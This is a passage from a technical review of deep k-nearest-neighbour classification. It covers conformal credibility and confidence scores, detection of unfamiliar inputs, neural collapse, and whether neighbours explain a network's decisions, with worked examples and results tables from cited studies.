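The methods so far decide from a single feature vector, usually from the network's last hidden layer. If the extractor has by then given an unusual input the same features as familiar ones, neither a neighbour vote nor a Gaussian process can detect it. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, also searches the earlier layers, where the input's features may still differ. It uses a network trained in the ordinary way and leaves its weights unchanged. With each label it gives two scores from a statistical method called conformal prediction, confidence and credibility, neither of which is the probability that the label is right.

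### From neighbours to a label

The system first runs every training example through the network and stores the output of each layer, which gives one memory bank per layer. To classify an input $x$, it runs $x$ through the network once and, at each layer, finds the $k$ training examples whose outputs are closest to that of $x$. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine similarity and an approximate search, because the first layers of their networks produce tens of thousands of numbers per image.

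For each candidate label $j$, the system then counts the neighbours that have a different label, over all $l$ layers:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\; \sum_{i \in N_\lambda(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_i \ne j],$$

where $N_\lambda(x)$ is the set of neighbours at layer $\lambda$. This count is the nonconformity score, and a low score means that the training data support the label.

To judge whether a score is low, the system needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. It computes the score of each calibration example with its true label. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of the $n$ calibration scores that are at least as high as the candidate's own:

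$$p_j(x) = \frac{\#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge \alpha(x,j)\}}{n} .$$

The method predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the prediction, and the confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

For example, suppose that a network has three layers and that $k = 5$:

| Layer | Labels of the neighbours | Neighbours not labelled A | Neighbours not labelled B |
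|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 A, 2 B | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 A, 1 B | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 A, 4 B | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 8 A, 7 B | 7 | 8 |

Suppose the calibration scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Two of the ten are at least 7, so A has a p-value of 0.2. One is at least 8, so B has a p-value of 0.1. The method predicts A with a confidence of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2. A vote at the last layer alone would have chosen B by four to one, and the softmax output, which depends on that layer, might well have done the same.

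The calibration step determines the two scores but hardly affects the label. A candidate with fewer mismatched neighbours never has a lower p-value, so unless p-values tie, the winner is the label with the most neighbours across all the layers. In the example, A wins by eight votes to seven. Each layer has the same number of votes, however close it is to the raw pixels. Papernot and McDaniel report that ties between p-values are rare. But if every candidate's score is above all the calibration scores, every p-value is zero and all the labels tie.

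### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction limits how often a system rejects the true label. It assumes that the $n$ calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains that the new input's score, computed with its true label, is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores if there are no ties. A system that rejects a label only when its score is among the highest 10% therefore rejects the true label at most 10% of the time, however good or bad the network is.

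This argument requires counting the new input's own score too. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the standard formula:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge \alpha(x,j)\} + 1}{n + 1} .$$

Papernot and McDaniel's formula omits the 1 that the standard p-value formula adds to both the numerator and the denominator. With ten calibration examples, their formula can give the true label a p-value of 0.1 or less 18% of the time, compared with at most 9% for the standard formula. The difference is negligible with the 750 or more calibration examples in their experiments. In the worked example, the standard p-values are 0.27 for A and 0.18 for B.

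A user can choose an error rate $\varepsilon$ and keep every label whose p-value exceeds it. The resulting prediction set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With the standard p-values in the example, the set contains both labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, only A at 0.2 and neither at 0.3. An empty set indicates that no label fits the input well. Confidence is the highest level $1-\varepsilon$ at which at most one label remains, and credibility is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the set becomes empty.

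An example in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) shows why both confidence and credibility are needed. Gammerman and Vovk applied conformal prediction to a support vector machine that reads handwritten digits. It labelled one 6 as a 4, with a confidence of 98.9% and a credibility of 1.4%. The high confidence meant that every label except 4 fitted badly, and the low credibility meant that 4 fitted badly too. They advise trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, for instance at least 5%.

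Deep k-nearest neighbours uses the split, or inductive, form of conformal prediction, which needs a separate calibration set but no retraining. The full form retrains or fine-tunes the model for every test input and every candidate label, which would be far too slow for most neural networks. The full form lets the model learn from all the labelled data, but this doesn't always give smaller prediction sets. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) that when data are scarce, fine-tuning on a wrong candidate label can bias the model towards that label enough for the prediction set to include it.

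### Accuracy and scores on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, the SVHN house numbers and GTSRB, which contains traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They used 75 neighbours per layer and, for calibration, took 750 images from each of the MNIST and SVHN test sets and 850 from the GTSRB test set.

| Dataset | Accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours | Accuracy of softmax |
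|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| GTSRB | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Changing the decision rule barely affected accuracy, but the datasets are small and have few classes, so the result may not hold for a task such as ImageNet.

Papernot and McDaniel also used the method to find labelling errors in the datasets. They looked for test images where its prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label. The MNIST and SVHN examples they show have labels that are clearly wrong or at least doubtful, including a 4 labelled as a 9.

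To test the scores on unfamiliar inputs, they gave each network images from another dataset, such as NotMNIST, or its own test images rotated by 45 degrees. NotMNIST consists of the letters A to J in computer fonts.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
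| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was much lower than softmax confidence in all four cases, but the two scores have different scales. With ten classes, the highest softmax probability can't be below 10%, whereas credibility can be zero. Credibility is also often low on familiar images, where softmax confidence is nearly always above 80%. A fairer test is to set a threshold for each score so that both accept the same share of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images each accepts.

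Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, including Papernot, ran this test on their own networks in *p-DkNN* (2022). They set the thresholds so that both methods accepted nearly the same share of familiar images, between 89% and 96% depending on the dataset. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Accepted by softmax | Accepted by deep k-nearest neighbours |
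|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 77.4% | 41.4% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% |

Deep k-nearest neighbours rejected more unfamiliar images than softmax did for the networks trained on clothes and house numbers, but fewer for those trained on digits and traffic signs. The large advantage it had on NotMNIST in the 2018 averages disappeared. The 2018 results therefore don't establish that credibility is generally the better detector.

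One weakness is that the nonconformity score counts labels and ignores distances. An input far from all the training data can therefore get the highest possible credibility if its neighbours share a label at every layer. Dziedzic and colleagues showed this with a network trained on three clusters of points in a plane. They placed a new cluster beyond one of the three, well outside the data. At a threshold that accepted 96.5% of familiar points, both deep k-nearest neighbours and softmax accepted every point in the new cluster.

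The method also raised accuracy on adversarial examples, but these early gains shrank under stronger tests.

### Credibility is not the chance of being right

Papernot and McDaniel describe credibility as well calibrated, but conformal prediction gives no reason to expect that labels with a credibility of 0.2 are right 20% of the time, which is what the term usually means. If a classifier never makes a mistake, its credibility is always the p-value of the true label. For exchangeable data, that p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if ties are broken at random, so about a fifth of the classifier's labels would have a credibility below 0.2 even though all of them are right.

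Papernot and McDaniel's own plots of accuracy against score also count against the claim. On familiar images, the softmax output came closer than credibility to the ideal line on which score and accuracy match. They acknowledge this but reply that softmax confidence is almost always above 0.8, whereas credibility uses the whole range on datasets with many difficult images. However, the p-values of true labels spread over the range by construction, so the spread is not evidence of calibration.

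*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the weaker claim that predictions with higher credibility are more likely to be right. This could be true even if the credibility values don't match how often predictions are right, but the conformal guarantee doesn't ensure it.

Confidence is also easy to misread. The guarantee is that at most 1% of all inputs get a wrong label with a confidence of 99% or more. If only 2% of inputs reach that confidence, half of those could be wrong. Papernot and McDaniel instead treat confidence as a statement about the probability that some other label is the true one.

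Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the corresponding error rate for two-class problems in which the system answers only when its prediction set contains exactly one label. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the single-label sets account for the remaining errors. If the sets miss the true label at a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, the error rate among single-label answers is

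$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single label})} .$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no sets are empty and 40% contain a single label. Then a quarter of those single labels are wrong, even though the 10% guarantee holds. Such a low share of single labels is plausible, since in one of their experiments a nearest-neighbour rule trained on 100 examples never gave single labels for more than about 40% of inputs, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

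The guarantee does help in choosing a threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs. If a system flags every input with a credibility of 0.05 or less, it will flag at most about 5% of familiar inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, because they aren't exchangeable with the calibration data, so how many of them the system catches has to be measured by experiment.

### Neighbours as explanations of images and text

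Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a known error. A popular ImageNet network had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and other researchers had suggested racial bias as the cause. Papernot and McDaniel looked at the ten nearest training images with that label, searching only the last hidden layer for this analysis. Seven showed black players, three showed white players, and many had a similar ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images with that label all showed white tennis players. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, perhaps alongside skin colour. The changed prediction is stronger evidence than the neighbours, because we can't tell from the neighbours alone which of their shared properties the network used.

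In *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the method to text, using networks trained on six tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They kept 75 neighbours per layer but used an exact search. Accuracy again barely changed, differing from softmax by at most 0.4 percentage points. This may be partly because they labelled the training examples with the network's own predictions rather than the true labels.

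Wallace and colleagues wanted to find out which words matter to a prediction. A common method is to delete one word at a time and measure how far the softmax confidence falls. They instead measured the fall in conformity, their term for the share of neighbours that have the predicted label. Conformity is a plain share rather than a conformal p-value, so it has no statistical guarantee.

The film-review sentences averaged 20 words. Conformity highlighted an average of 3.7 of them, compared with 5.8 for softmax confidence, and gave less weight to words such as "about" and "movie". It also handled context better. In 66 positive sentences, Wallace and colleagues put "terribly" before a word of praise, as in "terribly impressive", and ranked all the words from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.7 with softmax confidence, usually the most negative word or close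 to it, and 7.9 with conformity.

These comparisons rest largely on the researchers' own view of which words should matter. The method also misses some important words. If a review contains praise worded in four different ways, deleting one hardly changes the neighbours, so none of the four may seem important.

The method may be more useful for finding shortcuts that a network has learned. One of the six tasks was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In this dataset, certain words in the second sentence reveal the answer. Whenever "nobody" appeared in a contradiction, the conformity method ranked it the most important word.

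### Later versions with distances, or with a single layer

Dziedzic and colleagues write that the original method's uncertainty estimates are "not statistically well-founded". Their replacement, p-DkNN, compares distances instead of counting labels. At each layer it takes the nearest labelled examples and uses standard statistical tests to check whether one class is significantly closer to the input than the others, then combines the results across layers. It declines to answer if no class stands out or if the input lies too far outside the region occupied by the predicted class. Unlike with conformal p-values, a *small* p-value here is evidence in favour of a class.

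With the distance check, p-DkNN rejected every point in the far-away cluster. It accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the original method in six of the eight image tests, and both exceptions involved the house-number network. Softmax still did better than p-DkNN in three of the eight. p-DkNN's strict tests can also reject 10% of ordinary MNIST digits, so Dziedzic and colleagues loosened them and gave more weight to the deeper layers.

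Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, keep conformal prediction but search only one layer. Their system, CONFIDE, extends an earlier one called CONFINE to language models that classify text, such as BERT and RoBERTa. For each candidate label, the nonconformity score is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with the label}}{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with other labels}} .$$

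Gammerman and Vovk had described essentially the same score for nearest neighbours. The score can reveal an input that is far from all the stored points, which a count of labels cannot do. In the four-point example from the first section, with $k = 1$ and Euclidean distance, the query at (1, 0.9) has a ratio of 0.14 for its label B. The query at (100, 90) has a ratio of about 1 for both labels, because all four stored points are almost equally far from it.

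The last layer is often not the best one to use. On BERT-tiny, which has two layers, many of the best results came from the first. CONFIDE raised BERT-tiny's accuracy at recognising duplicate questions from 81.2% to 85.7%. The gains were much smaller on RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers. They ranged from 0.03 to 1.5 percentage points on seven tasks, and accuracy fell from 74.7% to 43.0% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. Vellore and Jha report the most accurate of the settings they tried, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

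Their results also show that a guarantee can hold on average but fail for one class. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, CONFIDE's prediction sets with BERT-tiny contained the right answer about as often as intended overall. But the system answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", and for these questions the sets left out the right answer far too often.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each class separately, comparing a candidate label only with calibration examples that have that label. This extends the guarantee to every class. On BoolQ it reduced the problem but did not remove it. A persistent shortfall suggests that the calibration and test examples were not exchangeable, because if they had been, any remaining shortfall should have been due to chance.

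## Why the hybrid and the softmax output can disagree

A neighbour vote and a linear head can assign different labels to the same feature vector because the vote depends on the stored examples near the query, while the head uses decision boundaries fixed during training. One distance rule is itself a linear head, and its formula shows the conditions under which the two methods agree.

### Nearest-mean classification is a linear head

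The nearest-mean rule, which prototypical networks use, picks the class whose average feature vector $m_c$ is closest to the query's vector $z$. The squared distance expands to

$$\lVert z - m_c\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,m_c\cdot z + \lVert m_c\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it can't affect which distance is smallest. Dropping it and reversing the sign gives a score to maximise:

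$$s_c = 2\,m_c\cdot z - \lVert m_c\rVert^2 .$$

The nearest-mean rule is equivalent to a linear head with weights $2m_c$ and constant $-\lVert m_c\rVert^2$ for each class $c$, where $m_c$ is the mean feature vector of that class. A trained head gives the same labels if its weights and constants match this form.

The match needn't be exact for the labels to agree. Adding the same vector to every class's weights, or the same number to every constant, raises all the scores equally, so the labels and softmax probabilities don't change. Multiplying all the weights and constants by the same positive number keeps the scores in order, which preserves the labels but changes the softmax probabilities. For example, a factor of ten turns a score difference of 0.1 into a difference of 1, which raises the winner's probability in a two-class problem from 52.5% to 73.1%.

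### A trained head on the four points

The four-point example from the first section has stored vectors (2, 1) and (3, 0.5) with label A, and (1, 1.1) and (0.9, 1) with label B. Consider a linear head with weights $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0, 1)$ and no constants. Its score for A is the first feature and its score for B is the second, so it labels all four stored points correctly. For the query at (1, 0.9) the three rules give:

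| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear head | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| Nearest mean | −0.46 | 1.79 | B |
| Vote with $k = 3$ | 1 vote | 2 votes | B |

The softmax output for A is 52.5%. The head disagrees with the vote because of where its border lies, not because it is linear. The nearest-mean rule also has a straight border, yet it gives the same answer as the vote. The head's border is the line where the two features are equal, which runs between the query and the B points. Many other straight lines also separate the four points, and some of them, including the border of the support vector machine described earlier, leave the query on B's side.

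Longer training might remove the disagreement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe a theorem that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. For almost every dataset of fixed features that a linear rule can separate perfectly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss drives the head towards the border with the widest margin. In the four-point example, the widest-margin head without constants puts the query in class B, so a head that starts with the weights above would eventually switch to the vote's answer.

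A query at (12, 2) shows a different kind of disagreement. The head's scores are 12 and 2, so the softmax output for A is over 99.99%. The vote also gives A, but the nearest stored point is about 9 units away, more than four times the largest distance between any two stored points, so the query is unlike anything in the bank. Softmax misses this because it depends only on the difference between the scores, which grows as a query moves away from the border. Applying softmax to the nearest-mean rule's scores doesn't fix the problem, because the term $\lVert z\rVert^2$ cancels, which removes the evidence that the query is far from both averages. The rule's score difference at (12, 2) is 31, so it gives A an even higher probability than the trained head does.

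### Density and spread around the query

A vote's border is also made of straight pieces, but there are many of them. With two classes and $k = 3$, A wins exactly when the second-nearest A example is closer than the second-nearest B example. Each comparison between a stored A vector $u_i$ and a stored B vector $u_j$ is linear in the query:

$$\lVert z - u_j\rVert^2 - \lVert z - u_i\rVert^2 = 2\,(u_i - u_j)\cdot\Big(z - \frac{u_i + u_j}{2}\Big).$$

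*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) proves that a two-class k-NN vote is equivalent to a network with one unit for each pair of examples with opposite labels. The network combines the units' outputs using ranked minima and maxima. The k-NN decision boundary can therefore bend around individual examples, which a single linear head's boundary can't do.

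The bends in the nearest-neighbour border matter most when the classes differ in spread. Suppose there is one feature, and class A has stored values of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, while class B has 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11. The averages are 0 and 10, so the nearest-mean rule puts the border at 5 and assigns a query at 5.5 to B. The three nearest stored values are 6, 3 and 9, so a vote among them assigns it to A. The vote seems more sensible, because the query lies within A's range and well outside B's. A trained linear head could also classify the query correctly by moving its border to about 7.5. With several features and irregular classes, a straight border may not be able to follow the data so closely.

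Most disagreements should occur near a border, where a small difference between the rules is enough to change the label. In a related result, *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) sets out conditions under which a k-NN vote probably agrees with the best possible classifier at a given point. The guarantee excludes a band on either side of the border. The band's width depends on how close the neighbours have to be to the query and how reliable the vote has to be.

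### Class sizes, feature length and label noise

The number of stored examples in each class directly affects the vote. Suppose A and B are equally common around a query, and someone then adds B examples until B outnumbers A ten to one throughout the bank. B now supplies about 91% of the neighbours. A head trained on the same unequal data should favour B too, ideally by raising B's score by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Class imbalance therefore causes the most trouble when the bank and the head's training set have different class proportions. The nearest-mean rule ignores class sizes, because a class's average doesn't show how many examples went into it.

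Cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vector, so a vote that uses it can't reproduce any decision boundary that depends on length. For example, doubling the query from (1, 0.9) to (2, 1.8) can't change the vote. The trained head also keeps its label because it has no constant terms, but its confidence in A rises from 52.5% to 55.0%. The nearest-mean rule has constant terms, and its label changes from B to A.

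Label noise has a more complicated effect. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, changed some of the training labels and examined the softmax outputs of the resulting networks. The outputs tended to match the mix of labels among the training images near the query. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels is replaced at random from $L$ classes, the right label should have a share of about

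$$1 - \gamma + \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

in each neighbourhood, and every other label a share of $\gamma/L$. For ten classes and 30% noise, these shares are 73% and 3%, and the softmax outputs on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern.

Evenly spread label noise rarely changes the most common label nearby, so it does little harm to the network or to a vote with many neighbours. With 20% of the MNIST labels changed at random, the network's accuracy stayed near 100%. A vote with $k = 1$ is much more fragile. With 20% uniform noise and ten classes, the nearest stored example has a wrong label about 18% of the time, even where all nearby labels were originally the same.

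Wrong labels concentrated in particular regions of the data mislead both the neighbour vote and the softmax output. If an annotator labels every poodle as a cat, a new poodle's neighbours are nearly all labelled "cat", and the network learns the same mistake. When Drory and colleagues concentrated the 20% of wrong labels in particular regions of the MNIST data, the network's accuracy fell to about 80%. High agreement between the vote and the softmax output therefore does not rule out systematic labelling errors.

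### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can bring a head close to the nearest-mean form without anyone asking for it. Papyan and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They made 300 or 350 passes through the data and continued well after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. During this last phase they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

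- The feature vectors of each class draw together around the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average $m_G$, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two approaches 96.4 degrees.
- The head's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as the class average, again measured from $m_G$.
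- The head's label becomes that of the nearest class average.

The last change follows from the two before it. Write $a_c = m_c - m_G$ for the centred average. The squared distance to a class average is then

$$\lVert z - m_c\rVert^2 = \lVert z - m_G\rVert^2 - 2\,a_c\cdot(z - m_G) + \lVert a_c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and after collapse the last term is too. The class with the nearest average is therefore the one with the largest $a_c\cdot(z - m_G)$. A head with weights proportional to $a_c$ and matching constants ranks the classes in the same order. Papyan and colleagues prove that a head fitted to fully collapsed features gives the label of the class with the nearest average, both for squared error and for the widest-margin solution that cross-entropy approaches.

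They also measured how often the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed on test images, with the means computed from the training images. The disagreement tended towards zero as training continued. The two rules must still have shared many mistakes on ImageNet, where the DenseNet reached only 62.4% accuracy.

The derivation above holds for any feature vector $z$, however far it lies from its class average. The head and the nearest-mean rule can therefore agree on test images whose features remain widely scattered, provided that the head's weights line up with the *training* averages. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, as other researchers had before them, that collapse does not extend to the test set. Their finding does not conflict with this result, because they recomputed the averages from the test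 images and so tested a stronger property.

Full collapse would also make a k-NN vote agree with the head. If each class's stored examples all lay at a single point, a query's $k$ nearest neighbours would all come from the nearest class, as long as that class had at least $k$ examples. Real features keep some scatter, which can change the vote near a class border.

Collapse usually requires favourable conditions. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four: the number of classes is at most one more than the number of features, the classes are the same size, similar feature vectors have the same label, and training continues past zero error. Papyan and colleagues had met the second condition by cutting their larger datasets to equal class sizes. Even favourable conditions aren't always enough. When Su and colleagues used TRADES, a training method intended to make networks resist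 adversarial examples, the features did not collapse although the loss came close to zero. The scatter within classes was roughly ten times larger than with another method of the same kind.

Language models meet none of the four conditions. Wu and Papyan trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. There were 29,233 classes, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), but at most 1,024 features, and some tokens were far more common than others. The same context could also be followed by different tokens. More than half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continued with a comma.

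The weights in these models didn't line up with the class averages, but the head and the nearest-mean rule still agreed far more often than they would by chance. Agreement generally increased with model size and training, and it was higher in models that predicted new text better. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement accounted for about half of the variation in the loss on new text. This correlation doesn't show that making the two rules agree would improve a model.

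### How often a vote and a network agree

Three studies measured how often the softmax label matches the label from an actual k-NN vote, and they found agreement between 88% and nearly 100%. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, used $k = 30$ on the features just before the final layer. They tested a two-layer network, a small convolutional network and a 28-layer residual network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Agreement rose during training and with network depth, and it was close to 100% for the deepest network.

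Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, instead copied the label of the single nearest training image by cosine distance. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset and repeated the search at several layers. On MNIST, agreement rose from 96.2% at the first layer to 99.8% at the last. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 32.8% to 88.1%.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) also used $k = 30$ in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, but they included a nearest-neighbour search on the softmax output, where the features are the class probabilities. The vote from that search disagreed with the network's prediction on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs.

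| Study | Vectors searched | $k$ | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Last hidden layer | 30 | Close to 100% in the deepest network |
| Yadav and Chaudhuri, MNIST | Last layer | 1 | 99.8% |
| Yadav and Chaudhuri, CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 1 | 88.1% |
| Baldock and colleagues | Softmax output | 30 | Over 99.99% |

The figure from Baldock and colleagues is the easiest to explain. Training images with nearly the same class probabilities as the query almost always have the same predicted label. If the network fits its training data well, this is also their true label, so the vote will rarely disagree with the softmax output. This near-perfect agreement does not show that a vote based on the network's earlier features would give the same result.

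The choice of layer doesn't explain the low figure for CIFAR-10, though. The last layer that Yadav and Chaudhuri searched normally produces the class scores, one step before the softmax output. The number of neighbours probably matters more, since a single neighbour can be mislabelled or untypical, and 30 neighbours would outvote it. Their residual network was also shallower (depth 10 rather than 28), and cosine distance ignores vector length. If the network hadn't fully fitted its training images, some stored labels would also have contradicted its predictions. With 1,000 test images, chance accounts for only about two percentage points in either direction. The studies differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't establish which one matters most.

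### Earlier layers and difficult images

The choice of layer matters more for difficult images. Baldock and colleagues define an input's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which every later k-NN vote matches the network's final label. They trained 250 networks for each combination of dataset and network type, holding out a random tenth of the training images each time. The networks were more likely to label a held-out image correctly when its prediction depth was low, and different networks usually gave such an image the same label. Labels that settled only in the last layers depended heavily on the random starting weights and on which images were in the training set.

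A nearest-neighbour vote at an early layer is sometimes right when the network is wrong. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 CIFAR-10 images that were hard for the network to classify when held out of training but easy when included with their labels. The network labelled 25% of these images correctly, whereas a vote at the fourth layer was right for 98%. But the selection used results from training on the images' true labels, so it doesn't show that the fourth layer is better in general. A user doesn't have the true label of a new image, and so couldn't use this procedure to decide when to trust the fourth layer.

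The hybrid and the softmax output can also disagree on adversarial examples, depending on which layer the hybrid uses. Su and colleagues found that an attack on an ordinary network moves an image's final features from near one class average to near another, so a distance rule at the last layer tends to repeat the network's mistake. At early layers, the altered images behaved much more like the originals, and a nearest-mean rule there labelled about 40% of them correctly, although the attack had reduced the network's own accuracy to about zero. This supports the idea behind deep k-nearest neighbours, which searches every layer. An attacker who knew about the early-layer rule could target it too, and the 40% doesn't measure how well it would resist such an attack.

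### What overfitting changes

Cohen and colleagues found close agreement only in networks that performed well on new images. To study the opposite case, they gave the training images random labels, which a network can memorise but can't use to predict anything. They compared the vote shares $p$ with the softmax probabilities $q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

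which is zero when the two are identical. Until the network had memorised the labels, the divergence followed the same course on training and test images. Afterwards it approached zero on the training images but rose on the test images and stayed high.

A plausible explanation is that the network has to separate similar images with different random labels, and does so in its last layers, where Cohen and colleagues found that memorisation takes place. A new image then falls among training images with mixed labels, and the softmax head still assigns it to one side of a decision boundary that reflects no real difference between classes.

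A weaker version of the effect appeared with true labels when the networks were trained in a way that encouraged overfitting, on only part of the data and without data augmentation or weight decay. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training and test divergences began to differ once the network classified every training image correctly. On CIFAR-100 they began to differ a little earlier, at a training accuracy of 90%. Linear classifiers fitted to the same features stayed much closer to the network throughout, as expected, because the network's last layer is also linear.

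This seems to contradict the work on neural collapse, where agreement improved after the training error reached zero. The contradiction is partly explained by what the two studies measured. Papyan and colleagues counted how often the labels differed, whereas the divergence also rises when the labels agree but the confidence doesn't. For example, an overfitted network may give a class a probability of 99.9% when only 20 of the image's 30 nearest neighbours belong to it. The data also differed. With true labels and plenty of images, a network can fit every training example while keeping the features of each class together, so the features of new images fall in the same region as the rest of their class. Zero training error is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and Cohen and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden gap between the training and test divergences instead.

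### Do the neighbours explain the network's decision?

A k-NN vote can be traced to the query's nearest training examples. A linear head doesn't use those examples when it classifies the query, so listing them shows where the network has placed the query but may not explain the head's label. In the four-point example, the trained head predicts A while the query's two nearest neighbours are both B, so it would make no sense to present them as the explanation for A. Yadav and Chaudhuri's results imply that the single nearest neighbour's label differs from the head's prediction for about 12% of CIFAR-10 test images.

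Even when the labels match, the nearest example may have had no effect on the border. The point closest to the query is (0.9, 1), at a distance of 0.14. Deleting it changes the vote with $k = 3$ from B to A, because the three nearest remaining points are one B and two As. The support vector machine's border doesn't move, because the deleted point isn't a support vector.

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested the connection in real networks. For each of 500 test images, they removed its $k$ nearest neighbours from the training set, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the image's predicted label had changed. They also removed the examples with the highest influence scores, which estimate how much the loss on the test image would change without each training example. For that comparison, they used 100 test images, searched only 1,000 training images for influential ones and retrained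 only the last layer. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

| Dataset | Examples removed | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 15 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST | Most influential | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Most influential | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

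On CIFAR-10, removing one neighbour changed a fifth of the labels, but removing twenty had no greater effect, so it is unclear how much the neighbours matter. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to replace the missing ones. That could explain why removing twenty does little harm, but then removing one should have changed almost no labels.

A simpler explanation is that retraining alone would have changed many of the labels. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so two networks trained on identical data can label the same image differently. If each is right 90% of the time, they can disagree on up to 20% of images. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report retraining the network with nothing removed, so their experiment can't separate the effect of removing the neighbours from the effect of retraining.

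The losses also suggest that retraining had an effect of its own. Removing an image's nearest neighbours from the training set should make the network worse at classifying that image. On CIFAR-10, however, the average loss on the test images fell for every value of $k$, and about 70% of the images had a lower loss than before. With one neighbour removed, the average fall was 0.41, more than four times its standard error. The new networks seem to have differed from the original in some general way unrelated to the removed images.

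Other studies confirm that labels of difficult images are unstable even when nobody removes their neighbours. Baldock and colleagues saw this across their 250 networks, although the training images also differed between networks. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared saved versions of a network from a single CIFAR-10 training run. Class probabilities varied much more between versions for images that the final network misclassified than for those it classified correctly.

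A better experiment would retrain the network several times on the full data and several times with $k$ random images removed, then compare both with retraining after the neighbours are removed. If the neighbours support the network's decision, removing them should change more predicted labels than either control, and the difference should grow with $k$.

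## Adding neighbour votes to the softmax probabilities

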